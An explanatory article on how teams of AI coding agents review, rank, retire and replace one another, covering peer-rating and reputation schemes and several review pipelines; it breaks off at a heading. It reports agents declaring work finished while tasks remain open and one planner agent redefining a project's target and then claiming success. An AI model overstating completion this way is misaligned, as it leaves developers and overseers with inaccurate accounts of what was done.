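# How AI coding agents evaluate and replace one another, and how reliable their judgements are

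## What a team of AI coding agents is

An AI coding agent is a program that writes, runs and corrects software, with a language model choosing each step. In a team of coding agents, one agent splits a software task into parts, others write the code, and often another checks the code before it is accepted. Developers use teams because agents can work on the parts in parallel and each agent has less to keep track of. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat single agents on long programming tasks at three to seven times the cost.

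Agents in these teams routinely review one another's work, and in some systems a managing agent also creates and retires workers. Their judgements in both cases are too unreliable to act on without an outside check, such as a test the agents did not write or a person's review of the change. In *TheBotCompany*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let one agent's pass-or-fail verdicts guide days of unattended programming, and they concede that this agent may wrongly accept or reject work.

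### The parts of an agent and of a team

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". A model alone can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, adds those abilities. It sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

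A model running in such a loop is an agent. People used to mean different things by the word, but in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness can be very simple. Samway and colleagues gave their agents little more than a command line. TheBotCompany's more elaborate harness condenses old text when the record grows too long, retries failed calls and extracts machine-readable decisions from the agents' prose.

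The context window is the text that a model can take in at one time. For an agent, it holds the task, the files it has opened and the output of its commands so far. Two agents that run on the same model share nothing unless the harness passes text between them. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a new team member receives the project's standing instructions and a brief from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A reviewing agent may therefore have no record of why the author chose one approach over another. This lack of context can hurt or help a review. The managers in TheBotCompany can schedule a worker "blind", with no access to the team's earlier discussion, so that the discussion does not bias an independent check.

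A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project's shared code. Reviewers see the changed lines, comment on them and decide whether to approve the merge. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Test results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but tests cover only the cases that their author thought of.

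The roles in a team go by many names. An orchestrator hands out tasks, collects the results and decides what happens next. It may be an agent or an ordinary program. A worker carries out a task. A reviewer judges work done by another agent or by another run of the same model. The reviewer's verdict is its decision to accept or reject the work, or its ranking of several attempts.

### From fixed roles to agent teams

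Early teams of AI coding agents copied the job roles of a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a single model the roles of chief executive, technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester, which worked through design, coding and testing by talking in pairs. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced the conversation with documents passed down a line of five roles, from product manager to test engineer. Its first versions missed errors in review, so the engineer agent was made to run its code against tests and retry up to three times. Both systems fixed the roles before any task arrived. In MetaGPT, according to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), this meant that each role worked from the previous role's output instead of the task's real files, so code accumulated where the architect's early design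 had put it, not where the task required it. By November 2025 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) was describing teams that developers assembled from role-specific agents in commercial tools. Its April 2026 update treated subagents, which one agent starts for a single piece of work, as close to standard, as Willison (2026) had a month earlier. By then Claude Code could coordinate agent teams itself, with a lead agent that can decide how many workers to start and what each should do. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default.

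### One feature request, step by step

In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) demonstrates such a team on Link Shelf, a small bookmarks application where a developer wants to add search. The team had a backend worker for the server, a frontend worker for the page and a tester. Osmani also recommends a permanent reviewer that can read and test code but not change it. If that reviewer replaced the tester, the request would run roughly as follows.

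1. The orchestrator reads the project and cuts the request into two tasks: a server function that takes a query and returns matching bookmarks, and a search box on the page. It starts a worker for each and writes their briefs. Nobody has produced anything to judge yet.
2. Each worker writes a plan. *The orchestrator may judge the plan.* In another of Osmani's demonstrations the lead rejected one because it lacked a step for changing the layout of the database. That was in March 2026. According to the documentation from Anthropic, Claude Code now approves a plan the moment it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so a team can have an approval step in which no agent judges anything.
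3. The backend worker builds its function and messages the frontend worker the format of the results. *The frontend worker judges that message*, if only tacitly, by building on it instead of querying it.
4. The backend worker marks its task complete. This can trigger a hook, a script that the harness runs at set moments. If the script runs the tests and they fail, the harness refuses the completion and the worker carries on. A program makes this check, with no agent's opinion in it.
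5. *The reviewer judges the code.* It reads the changed lines, runs the tests and a security scan, and gives a verdict. Suppose it finds that a query with an apostrophe breaks the database command. It rejects the work, the worker repairs it, and the reviewer accepts the new version. The search box goes through the same check.
6. If a worker keeps running into the same error, *the orchestrator judges the worker*. Osmani's rule is to stop an agent after three or more stuck attempts and give the task to a fresh one.
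7. *The orchestrator judges whether the whole request is done.* This goes wrong in practice. Anthropic warns that the lead may declare the team finished while tasks remain open. Samway and colleagues saw the same in leads that kept working alongside their workers: they often acted on partial results or ended the task early, and with minimal instructions their teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead waited.
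8. The orchestrator opens a pull request, and the developer reads it before merging.

The decision to stop a stuck worker is the only one that is a judgement about an agent. The other decisions are about a plan, a message or a piece of code, and they need less evidence. For example, one reproducible failure is enough to reject a patch. Stopping a worker takes more evidence because three failures on the same error may mean that the worker is going in circles, or that the task is impossible as written.

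### What "replacing an agent" can mean

An instruction to replace the backend worker could refer to four different things.

| What someone replaces | What goes | What can stay |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The code | One version of the change | The worker, its role and its model |
| The running instance | The conversation in its context window | The role, the model and the files on disk |
| The worker role | The instructions, tool list and permissions | The model |
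| The underlying model | The system that generates the text | The role's instructions and tools |

Replacing code is the most common case, and the worker that wrote the rejected version usually writes the next one. A lead could also give several workers the same task and keep the best result. Lyu and colleagues describe Claude Code's teams as working this way, although Anthropic's documentation mainly describes teammates that divide a shared task list.

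In the harness that Samway and colleagues built, the lead delegates by calling a tool with a task and, optionally, the identifier of an existing worker. A worker identified this way resumes with its whole conversation intact. To replace a worker, the lead leaves the identifier out, and the harness starts a new one with an empty context window. The new worker is no more skilled than the old one, but it starts without the dead ends that cluttered the old conversation and without anything the old worker had learned.

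A role can be little more than a paragraph of instructions and still greatly affect a team's results. All the roles in ChatDev ran on the same model, ChatGPT-3.5, and differed only in the system prompt, the standing text that a harness places before the conversation. When Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from those prompts, the share of generated programs that ran at all fell from 88% to 58%. Current models may depend less on such prompting, but the experiment shows that changing the prompts alone can make results much better or worse.

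When Samway and colleagues changed only the workers' model, the effect depended on the workers' role. They kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as lead and swapped the workers from Sol to Luna, a much cheaper model of the same family. When the Luna workers explored and planned, the team achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain over a single agent for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol working alone. An orchestrator that had seen Luna only as a programmer would have had good reason to stop using it for coding, but not for planning. In Claude Code, changing a teammate's model also means replacing the instance, because the harness fixes each teammate's model when it starts.

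"Firing" an agent usually means no longer calling a configuration, though the vocabulary of employment obscures this. In TheBotCompany, managers "hire" a worker by writing a skill file, a short text that names the worker's role, its manager, its grade of model and the tools it may use. In each cycle, the manager issues a schedule of which workers run. A worker left off the schedule does nothing, and the model behind it remains available to every other role. In Claude Code, the lead sends a teammate a shutdown request, which the teammate can refuse with an explanation. A reusable role definition remains after the session that used it ends.

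### Commenting, recommending and deciding

A reviewer's power depends on what the harness does with its output. If a reviewer writes "this change breaks search", the harness might send the worker back to its task, or it might let every agent ignore the comment.

Some reviewer agents can only comment, and no other agent has to act on what they write. *Agents with Feelings* (2026) describes a team with two such reviewers. One looks for defects, weak robustness and poor style, and the other assesses maintainability, performance and room for extension. A supervisor agent merges their comments, discards those that are redundant or unsupported, and decides whether the code needs revision. A mistake by either reviewer does little harm if the supervisor notices it.

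A recommendation goes further by proposing an outcome, but someone else makes the choice. The verdict of Osmani's reviewer is binding within the team, because the lead agent sees only code that the reviewer has passed. The same verdict becomes a recommendation at the pull request, where the developer still reads the change.

In TheBotCompany, a verification manager agent named Apollo issues a pass or a fail in a fixed format, and the orchestrator, in this case an ordinary program, acts on it. A pass moves the project to its next milestone. A fail returns the work for correction with half the previous budget of work cycles, so a milestone with a budget of *b* cycles gets at most log₂ *b* rounds of correction, rounded down, or three rounds for a budget of eight. No person confirms either verdict, so the project also moves on after a wrong pass. While the system was building a compiler for the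 typesetting language LaTeX, Apollo passed a change that satisfied its unit tests. In the next planning cycle, an automated comparison showed that the compiler's pages matched the reference output less well than before (97.51%, down from 97.88%), and the planning manager had the change undone.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes giving agents this authority over most pull requests. Agent sign-off would replace human approval for routine features, bug fixes and dependency updates, but a human would stay involved where a named person must bear legal accountability. This is a position paper, and much of the sign-off it describes consists of test coverage and security scans, which ordinary programs produce. Osmani, by contrast, argues that human review is the safety system until checking catches up with code generation. In Claude Code, no agent in a team can answer a permission prompt for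 the user, and in automatic mode a classifier treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted input. A reviewing agent's favourable verdict therefore doesn't count as the developer's consent to a risky command.

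## How one agent reviews another's work

The meaning of a verdict depends on what the reviewer had to work with and on the form of its answer. One reviewer of the Link Shelf search might see only the changed lines, while another has the whole project, the developer's request and a command line. If both report no problems, the second report is stronger evidence that there are none.

### What a reviewer receives

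The smallest useful input is the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. Engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare first put a diff into a rough prompt and asked a language model to find bugs, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The model reported syntax errors that did not exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. Some of these mistakes may have occurred because a diff often leaves out the rest of the function. Other kinds of material let a reviewer judge more, but each can also mislead it.

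| Material | What it lets the reviewer judge | How it can mislead |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The diff | Errors visible in the changed lines | Code outside the diff may already handle the problem |
| The repository | Whether the change breaks something elsewhere | The existing code may be wrong too |
| The request or plan | Whether the change does what the developer wanted | The request may be vague or out of date |
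| Test output | Whether the code worked in the cases that ran | The tests may omit the case that fails |
| The author's own account | What the author intended, and why | It may claim checks that never took place |

The original request matters when code runs well but does the wrong thing. In an example from an Anthropic training course, an agent reviews a status panel for insurance claims that fetches its data again each time the page redraws. Nothing in the diff looks broken, but the project's plan requires the panel to cache its results because the service behind it allows only 50 requests a second. The reviewer finds the fault because it has the plan as well as the diff.

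An author's statement that all tests pass is unverified until the reviewer sees the output or runs the tests. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar rule for other review programs: Claude Code's `/ship` command treats comments from added bots as claims to check against the code. As a precaution, the reviewer can also work without seeing the author's reasoning. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a second agent that reads each diff in a fresh context before the pull request exists.

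### What a reviewer returns

A developer can check a review comment against the lines it refers to, but the absence of comments is harder to interpret. Claude Code's local review has an effort setting that runs from low to max. At low, the reviewer reports only the findings it is most confident about, so a clean result rules out less than it would at max. Teams can also tell the hosted version to cap the number of minor comments or skip certain files, and a lack of comments on those files means only that no agent reviewed them.

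Some reviewers return a score, so an ordinary program can decide which findings to keep. A post on nikiforovall.blog (2026) describes a security review in which separate agents score their confidence in each suspected flaw and the workflow drops any that score below 8. The post argues for a number because an instruction to "keep the good ones" would make the parent agent, which is the least able to be impartial, judge the findings again. Developers can adjust the threshold after looking at real runs, but they have no basis for reading the score as a probability until they check how often past findings with each score were right.

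An accept-or-reject verdict, such as the one TheBotCompany's verifier gives, is easier for a harness to act on but doesn't show the reasons. Accepting a change takes more evidence than rejecting it, because acceptance implies that no serious bug remains, even in parts the reviewer never looked at.

A reviewer can also correct the program. Claude Code's local review has an option that applies its findings to the developer's files. `/ship` opens a pull request, runs a review, fixes the findings it judges valid and then watches the pull request for up to seven days, working on failed checks and new comments. These fixes need review too, because the reviewer has now written code. The developer also learns little about the first version from a corrected one unless the harness keeps the review findings with it.

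### Anthropic's Code Review, step by step

Code Review is Anthropic's hosted service for reviewing pull requests on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The documentation from Anthropic sets out the following sequence.

1. A review starts when a pull request opens, after every push of new code, or when someone asks for one in a comment. The team chooses which.
2. Several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel. Each looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security holes or regressions, which are faults in something that used to work. They also receive the team's own review instructions.
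3. A verification step checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves and discards false alarms. A team can raise the bar here, for example by requiring a citation of file and line for any claim about behaviour, so that an agent can't infer what a function does from its name.
4. The system merges duplicates and ranks what remains by severity. "Important" marks a bug worth fixing before the merge, "Nit" a minor point, and "Pre-existing" a bug that the change did not introduce.
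5. It posts the findings as comments on the relevant lines, with a summary. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

Steps 2 and 3 affect different errors. Searching in parallel gives the system more chances to notice a bug. Verification can only remove findings, so it cannot recover a bug that every search agent missed. It reduces false rejections, but makes a false acceptance more likely whenever it discards a real bug.

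Code Review itself cannot approve or block a change. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, left approval to people. The service reports to GitHub through a check, the same mechanism that shows whether tests passed. This check always ends as "neutral", whether the review found nothing, found serious problems or crashed. A team that wants findings to block a merge has to write its own script that reads the number of findings at each severity and fails if any are important.

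Since November 2026, a separate agent has been able to approve changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic now bundles Code Review with two agents in beta. PR Steward repairs failed checks and answers review comments but cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals reads the team's policy from a file in the repository and can approve routine changes and send others to a person. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that if the team has also switched on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can reach the shared code without human involvement. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the product may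 miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

Whether an agent's approval is enough also depends on the repository's rules. GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number, so Anthropic's course advises teams that want a person's approval to require it from the code's named owners.

### Votes and risk tiers on the Claude Code team

Anthropic's programmers use a stricter review process than customers get by default. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang aim for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. By Anthropic's own count, the share of changes the team had to undo fell while output grew.

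On every pull request, agents search for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. A finding becomes a comment only if enough of them agree, according to a summary of the post by the Japanese technology site @IT, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* ("Still worn out by pull requests?"). Suppose three voting agents each recognise a real bug 80% of the time and dismiss a false alarm 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three rule keeps 89.6% of real bugs and lets through 10.4% of false alarms. A unanimous rule lets through 0.8% of false alarms but discards almost half of the real bugs.

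The verifiers' votes may well not be independent. A verifier that sees the other votes may follow them, so the security plugin described on nikiforovall.blog hides its three verifiers' votes from each other. Hiding the votes does not remove mistakes that come from the model itself, and paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every voter on Anthropic's team is Claude.

A finding that survives the vote blocks the merge until the author fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason. A separate security review and the ordinary automated tests can also block the merge.

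A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. According to @IT's summary of the tiers, low-risk changes, such as documentation, wording, features for internal use and additions that a switch can turn off, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, as do changes to sensitive parts such as the automatic updater and the system prompts, and the riskiest code needs two people's. A second classifier can still require human approval where the tier does not. The tier reflects how much harm a mistake would do and is not evidence that the code is correct. If the first classifier wrongly rates a dangerous change as low-risk and the second one agrees, the change can merge with only the agents' approval. The team does not yet have a mechanism that automatically tightens approval when failures rise, and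 its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a night. The team traced the lines the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first review. The reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time, so lines it had not flagged earlier were not necessarily sound. According to paddo, the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The average number of reviews before a pass fell from 2.08 to 1.32. This drop does not show that the reviews became more accurate, because a reviewer that missed more bugs would also pass code sooner.

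### Cloudflare's specialists and coordinator

After their single-prompt experiment failed, Cloudflare's engineers divided the work among several agents. They built the system around OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and by April 2026 had run it on tens of thousands of merge requests, GitLab's term for pull requests.

1. An engineer opens a merge request, and an automated job collects its details and the settings for the review. If an optional template fails to load, the review continues without it. If the job can't reach GitLab, it stops.
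2. The job starts a coordinator agent and passes it a prompt containing the details of the merge request.
3. The coordinator calls a tool that launches up to seven reviewers. Their subjects include security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and Cloudflare's internal engineering rules.
4. Each reviewer works in its own session with its own instructions. It may open source files and search the codebase as it sees fit, and it returns its findings in a fixed format.
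5. The coordinator removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem really is and posts a single comment.
6. The system approves clean code. It blocks the merge when it finds a serious problem or a security vulnerability.

This gives Cloudflare's system a power that Code Review lacks, and much of that power depends on one agent's judgement of severity. The coordinator has to recognise when two specialists have reported the same flaw and when a specialist has exaggerated. It does not see which tools a specialist used, so it can't use that information to tell whether a finding followed a long search or a quick look at one file.

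A programmer writing on alexop.dev rebuilt the design for his own machine and changed this part. In his version, one agent maps the repository, specialists review it, a stronger model tries to refute each finding in isolation, and a coordinator then assembles the report. The separate refutation makes his design closer to Anthropic's. It requires more model calls, but an agent examining one finding has fewer distractions than a coordinator that is also sorting all the others.

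### Reading code and running it

A reviewer that only reads code has to predict what the code will do. In the Link Shelf example, it might notice that the search function pastes the user's text straight into a database command and infer that an apostrophe would break the command. A reviewer that can run the program sends such a query and gets an error. This evidence is much easier to check than an argument because the developer can repeat the query.

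Running code checks it only on the inputs that someone tried. The insurance panel in Anthropic's course had another fault. When a request failed, the program logged the whole response, including the policyholder's name. Tests of the panel's behaviour could all pass despite this fault, but a reviewer can see it in one line of the code. The Claude Code team therefore uses both methods. Claude has to run the tests and the build and show the output before a pull request exists, and the second agent then reads the diff.

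*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) brought prominence to the idea of a judge that gathers its own evidence. Before then, researchers often gave a language model a finished answer and asked it for a score. In the 2024 experiment, three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted the same set of AI development tasks. Three human experts, a plain language model and an agent judge then assessed the results. The agent judge performed comparably to the humans and better than the plain model on the more complex evaluations. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), each of the 55 tasks had a hierarchy of requirements, which the agent judge assessed one by one. It could also follow how an agent had reached its result. An evaluator can learn more about an agent from those steps than from the finished code, because careful testing and a lucky guess can produce identical programs.

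*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent judges that plan their inquiry, use tools to verify claims, work in groups and keep a memory between cases. A later survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), counts a system as an agent judge only if it carries out checks and uses the results before giving a verdict, so asking several models to score the same fixed material does not qualify. By that standard, a vote among verifiers adds evidence only if they look something up or run something; otherwise it adds opinions about evidence the first reviewer already had.

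A judge can also create the situation it needs to observe. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies characters in a simulated world, not programmers. Its judge enters the world, asks another agent to fetch a coffee, and checks whether the agent does it after agreeing to. The equivalent in code review is a reviewer that writes a test for a case the code's author never tried.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

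All the reviewers above judge one piece of work against a standard. A lead agent that gives the same task to several workers must instead decide which result is best, and it can rank the results correctly even when all of them are wrong.

Producing several attempts helps only to the extent that the selector can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. If each attempt is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83%, but a selector that picks at random still delivers correct code only 30% of the time. A selector that picks a correct attempt in 60% of the cases where at least one exists delivers correct code about 50% of the time.

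Real attempts are less independent than this. When paddo replayed one change from a production project, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs. A selector choosing among those four could only have picked a failure, so selectors need the option to reject every attempt. The attempt a selector picks should go through the same review as a single submission.

A reviewer with several attempts can also run them all on the same input and look for differences. If two versions of the Link Shelf search return different bookmarks for one query, at least one is wrong, unless the request left the answer open. If they agree, they may still share a mistake. Ranking the attempts also reveals little about the workers' ability, because when five runs of one model start from the same brief, the run that wrote the best version has no skill that the other four lack.

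## How agents are removed and replaced

When a lead agent ranks five attempts at the Link Shelf search and discards the code from four, all five workers remain available. Removing a worker requires a further step that uses judgements of the work to decide who works next. Some systems make this decision with a formula that adds up the agents' ratings of one another, while others leave it to a managing agent's discretion.

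### Peer rating in DyLAN

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DyLAN, a system that starts with more agents than it needs and keeps those whose answers the others rate most highly. Most of its agents are roles, such as "Algorithm Developer" or "Unit Tester", that run on the same model with different prompts, so dropping one removes a role but leaves the model in use.

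1. All the candidates work on a task in rounds. After the first round, each agent reads the answers from the round before and then writes its own. On programming tasks, agents that write code and agents that review it take turns, for up to six rounds.
2. A sentence at the end of each prompt asks the agent to score the earlier answers from 1 to 5. The harness divides an agent's scores by their sum, so that its ratings add up to 1. It also shuffles the answers beforehand, because a model may favour an answer for its place in the list.
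3. After the last round, the harness gives the agents in that round a starting contribution. On programming tasks, it shares a total of 1 equally among those whose final code has no syntax errors.
4. The harness then works backwards through the rounds. An agent's contribution in an earlier round is the sum of the ratings it received, each multiplied by the contribution of the agent that gave it.
5. The harness adds up each agent's contributions over all rounds and keeps the *k* agents with the highest totals.

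In simplified notation, the formula for step 4 is

*C*(*i*, *t* − 1) = Σⱼ *C*(*j*, *t*) × *w*(*j*, *i*)

where *C*(*i*, *t*) is the contribution of agent *i* in round *t*, and *w*(*j*, *i*) is the rating that agent *j* gives to *i*'s answer from the round before. The total in step 5, which Liu and colleagues call the Agent Importance Score, is *I*(*i*) = Σₜ *C*(*i*, *t*). The contributions in each round add up to 1, and a rating counts for more if it comes from an agent with a large contribution.

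Suppose agents X, Y and Z work for two rounds, and the harness will keep two of them. Each agent rates all three earlier answers, including its own.

| Rater | Rater's final-round contribution | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Rating of Z |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Z's contribution in the earlier round is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. Adding its final-round contribution of 0.2 gives a total of 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.88 for X and 0.64 for Y, so the harness drops Z.

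If X instead rates the same three answers 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the totals become 0.88 for X, 0.54 for Y and 0.58 for Z, and the harness drops Y. The code is the same as before, but X has moved 0.2 of its rating from Y to Z. Neither calculation includes a test of correctness.

These simplified numbers break two of DyLAN's rules. Ratings must be at least 1, and the agents that share the final-round contribution must get equal parts. The reversal can still happen under those rules. Suppose X, Y and Z each start with a third of the contribution and score the answers of X, Y and Z, in that order. X gives 5, 3 and 2, Y gives 3, 5 and 2, and Z gives 3, 3 and 4. Z then has the lowest total. If X changes its scores to 5, 1 and 4, Y has the lowest.

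Apart from the syntax check, the formula for programming tasks depends only on the agents' opinions. An agent whose final code has a syntax error gets no contribution for that round, and its ratings of the others don't count. Code that runs but returns the wrong bookmarks gets the same starting share as correct code.

### How well peer rating chooses

Choosing agents by ratings of this kind can still produce a better team. Liu and colleagues tried the method with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. They started with six writers and six reviewers and kept four of each.

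| Team | Problems solved | Model calls per problem |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All 12 candidates | 76.2% | 23.0 |
| Eight chosen at random | 75.6% | 17.7 |
| Eight chosen by GPT-4 from the role descriptions | 78.0% | 16.4 |
| Eight chosen by peer rating | 82.9% | 16.9 |

The random team did no better than the full one, so the improvement came from which agents were removed, not just from having fewer. GPT-4 left out the syntax checker and the unit tester, two candidates that can run code. The peer ratings kept both, presumably because the other agents had found their output useful. Peer rating has an advantage over choosing by job description because the raters have seen what each agent does.

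The benchmark's tests measured whole teams, though, and only after the selection, so they don't show that all four dropped agents were worse than every agent that stayed. A developer also can't tell from the score how many agents to drop. When Liu and colleagues cut the team further, to three writers and two reviewers, it solved 75.6%, slightly less than the original twelve.

They also compared the importance scores with Shapley values, a standard measure of how much a team's results improve, on average, when a given member joins. Calculating Shapley values requires the correct answers and many runs with different combinations of agents. The comparison used general knowledge questions, not code. When at least one agent's role matched the subject, the importance scores were closer to the Shapley values than equal scores were. When no role matched, they were slightly further away than equal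 scores. Peer rating may therefore be least reliable when a team lacks the expertise a task needs, which is also when a developer would most want to change the team.

Role names were sometimes a poor guide to the scores. One of the "Doctor" agent's highest-scoring subjects was high school computer science. The doctor prompt may have happened to produce useful answers, or the other agents may have overrated them. The importance score alone isn't enough to tell which.

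DyLAN can also remove agents in the middle of a task. A separate language model ranks the current answers, and only the agents that gave the best two continue. Liu and colleagues suspect that this helps by filtering out temporary mistakes, such as invented facts. Because these mistakes are temporary, they are a weak reason to permanently remove the role that produced them.

### Reputations that change after each task

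The harness stops calling an agent that does badly in DyLAN's trial, so the agent has no chance to improve its score. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each agent a reputation that starts at 0.5 and changes as it works. Agents rate one another's solutions but not their own, and ratings from agents with higher reputations carry modestly more weight. If reputations stay between 0 and 1, the most trusted agent's rating counts at most about 2.7 times as much as the least trusted agent's.

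An agent's reputation rises if its weighted score reaches a set threshold and falls if it does not. The printed formula for the fall is

new reputation = *r* − 0.1 × *w* × *r*

where *r* is the old reputation, *w* is the score and 0.1 is the default penalty. It contains a mistake, because a worse score produces a smaller penalty. With scores between 0 and 1, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 for a score of 0.5, but only 0.005 for a score of 0.1. A score of zero costs it nothing. Lou and colleagues write that lower scores should reduce reputation more, so this may be a misprint and their program may use a different formula.

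DRF chooses agents by reputation and cost, with a bonus for those it has rarely used. An agent that had an unlucky start can therefore still get work, which provides more evidence for deciding whether to remove it.

With three agents selected from 18, DRF solved 92.9% of the HumanEval problems and DyLAN solved 88.3%. All 18 ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1. Lou and colleagues created the "low ability" agents by prompting them to give mostly incorrect answers. Such agents are much easier to detect than a competent agent that occasionally misses a case, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reputations would identify an agent with that subtler weakness.

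### Hiring and retiring in TheBotCompany

TheBotCompany has three permanent managers: Athena plans the project, Ares runs the programming and Apollo verifies the results. Each manager hires its own workers by writing skill files and retires them when it sees fit. The system uses no importance scores or reputations, and Lyu and colleagues set no number of failures after which a worker must be retired. They model retirement on human teams, so a worker can be retired for reasons other than poor work. For example, a team may close a prototyping role once the software's design has settled.

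Managers make these staffing decisions while the team works through milestones, which are pieces of the project with their own objectives.

1. Athena defines a milestone and gives it a budget of work cycles.
2. In each cycle, Ares assesses progress and issues a schedule. It can call existing workers, rewrite their skill files or create new roles.
3. The scheduled workers run one after another. Each starts with an empty conversation and a file of notes from its earlier work.
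4. When Ares judges the milestone complete, it submits a claim to that effect.
5. Apollo checks the claim, with testers of its own if it wants them, and issues a pass or a fail.
6. After a fail, the orchestrator passes Apollo's feedback to Ares, which decides who makes the repair.

Apollo can reject a worker's code but cannot retire the worker, because each manager may hire and schedule only its own staff. Ares, which has followed the work from cycle to cycle, decides whether to retire the programmer. In a copy of what appears to be an older project page for TheBotCompany, Apollo was instead the HR manager for the whole team, and underperformers would "get retrained or replaced".

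TheBotCompany starts a new conversation each time it calls a worker, so every call replaces the running instance. The worker's notes and its skill file, which records conventions and known pitfalls, preserve its experience between calls. If a manager gives the job to a new role, the new worker may lack those notes.

### Four projects and their verdicts

Lyu and colleagues ran TheBotCompany on four projects, giving it a brief of 20 to 80 words for each and no further human instructions. The projects took 142 hours in total and cost about $1,500.

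| Project | Milestones | Work cycles | Apollo's verdicts | Share rejected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Simulator of Apple's M2 processor | 12 | 105 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Database engine | 4 | 17 | 4 | 0% |
| LaTeX compiler | 95 | 392 | 97 | 18.6% |
| Python interpreter | 53 | 102 | 27 | 0% |
| Total | 164 | 616 | 147 | 12.9% |

Lyu and colleagues describe all 164 milestones as completed, but Apollo cannot have passed them all, because the Python interpreter had 53 milestones and only 27 verdicts. A milestone can end without a verdict, for instance when its budget runs out before Ares claims completion.

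Apollo rejected nothing on the two projects with exact, automatic acceptance tests. Lyu and colleagues infer that it was confirming work that already passed. This is plausible because workers who can run the tests will usually find a failure before Apollo does, but a verifier that approved everything would also have rejected nothing. On the compiler, where the team was trying to improve a similarity score, Apollo rejected 18 of 97 claims. These rejections caught real regressions, but the rate does not show how many faulty changes Apollo approved.

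All four projects ended with the agents claiming success, but for the compiler that claim depended on a change of target. The brief asked for PDF files bit-for-bit identical to those of an existing LaTeX compiler. Athena decided that this was unattainable and, at milestone 29, switched to measuring how closely the pages matched, pixel by pixel. The new target was reasonable, but the compiler didn't meet the one in the brief. Athena stopped at an average match of 99.21%. Its closing statement also mentions a remaining gap of 2.12%, which corresponds to the 97.88% match on one test document, not the average.

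### Whose mistake was it?

Milestone M92 was the change to the LaTeX compiler that passed Apollo's unit tests but made the pages match less well. The mistake began in the planning. Athena had a list of eight layout techniques that had already failed, including inserting alignment markers in paragraphs. It reasoned that putting the markers in section headings was a different technique and ordered the change. Athena later had the change undone and added a ninth entry to the list.

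Seventeen cycles later, in milestone M95, the team tried markers in headings again with a different line height. This time Apollo failed the milestone because the match had dropped to 97.31%. Athena then declared the project complete instead of looking for a tenth technique.

The published account gives no sign that the programmers carried out these two milestones badly. If Ares had retired a worker over a failed milestone, the worker would have lost its place for following Athena's plan. Apollo also wrongly accepted unit tests as sufficient evidence in M92. But Athena and Apollo are permanent, so no agent in the system could have replaced either. The team recovered by keeping its members and improving the information they worked from.

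The clearest replacements in the published results were triggered by elapsed time, not by the quality of an agent's work. Twice during the Python interpreter project, Athena exceeded its time limit. The orchestrator restarted it with the project's saved state, and the new instance produced a valid milestone. An ordinary program made the decision to restart, and Athena's role did not change.

### What the benchmark can tell about retirement

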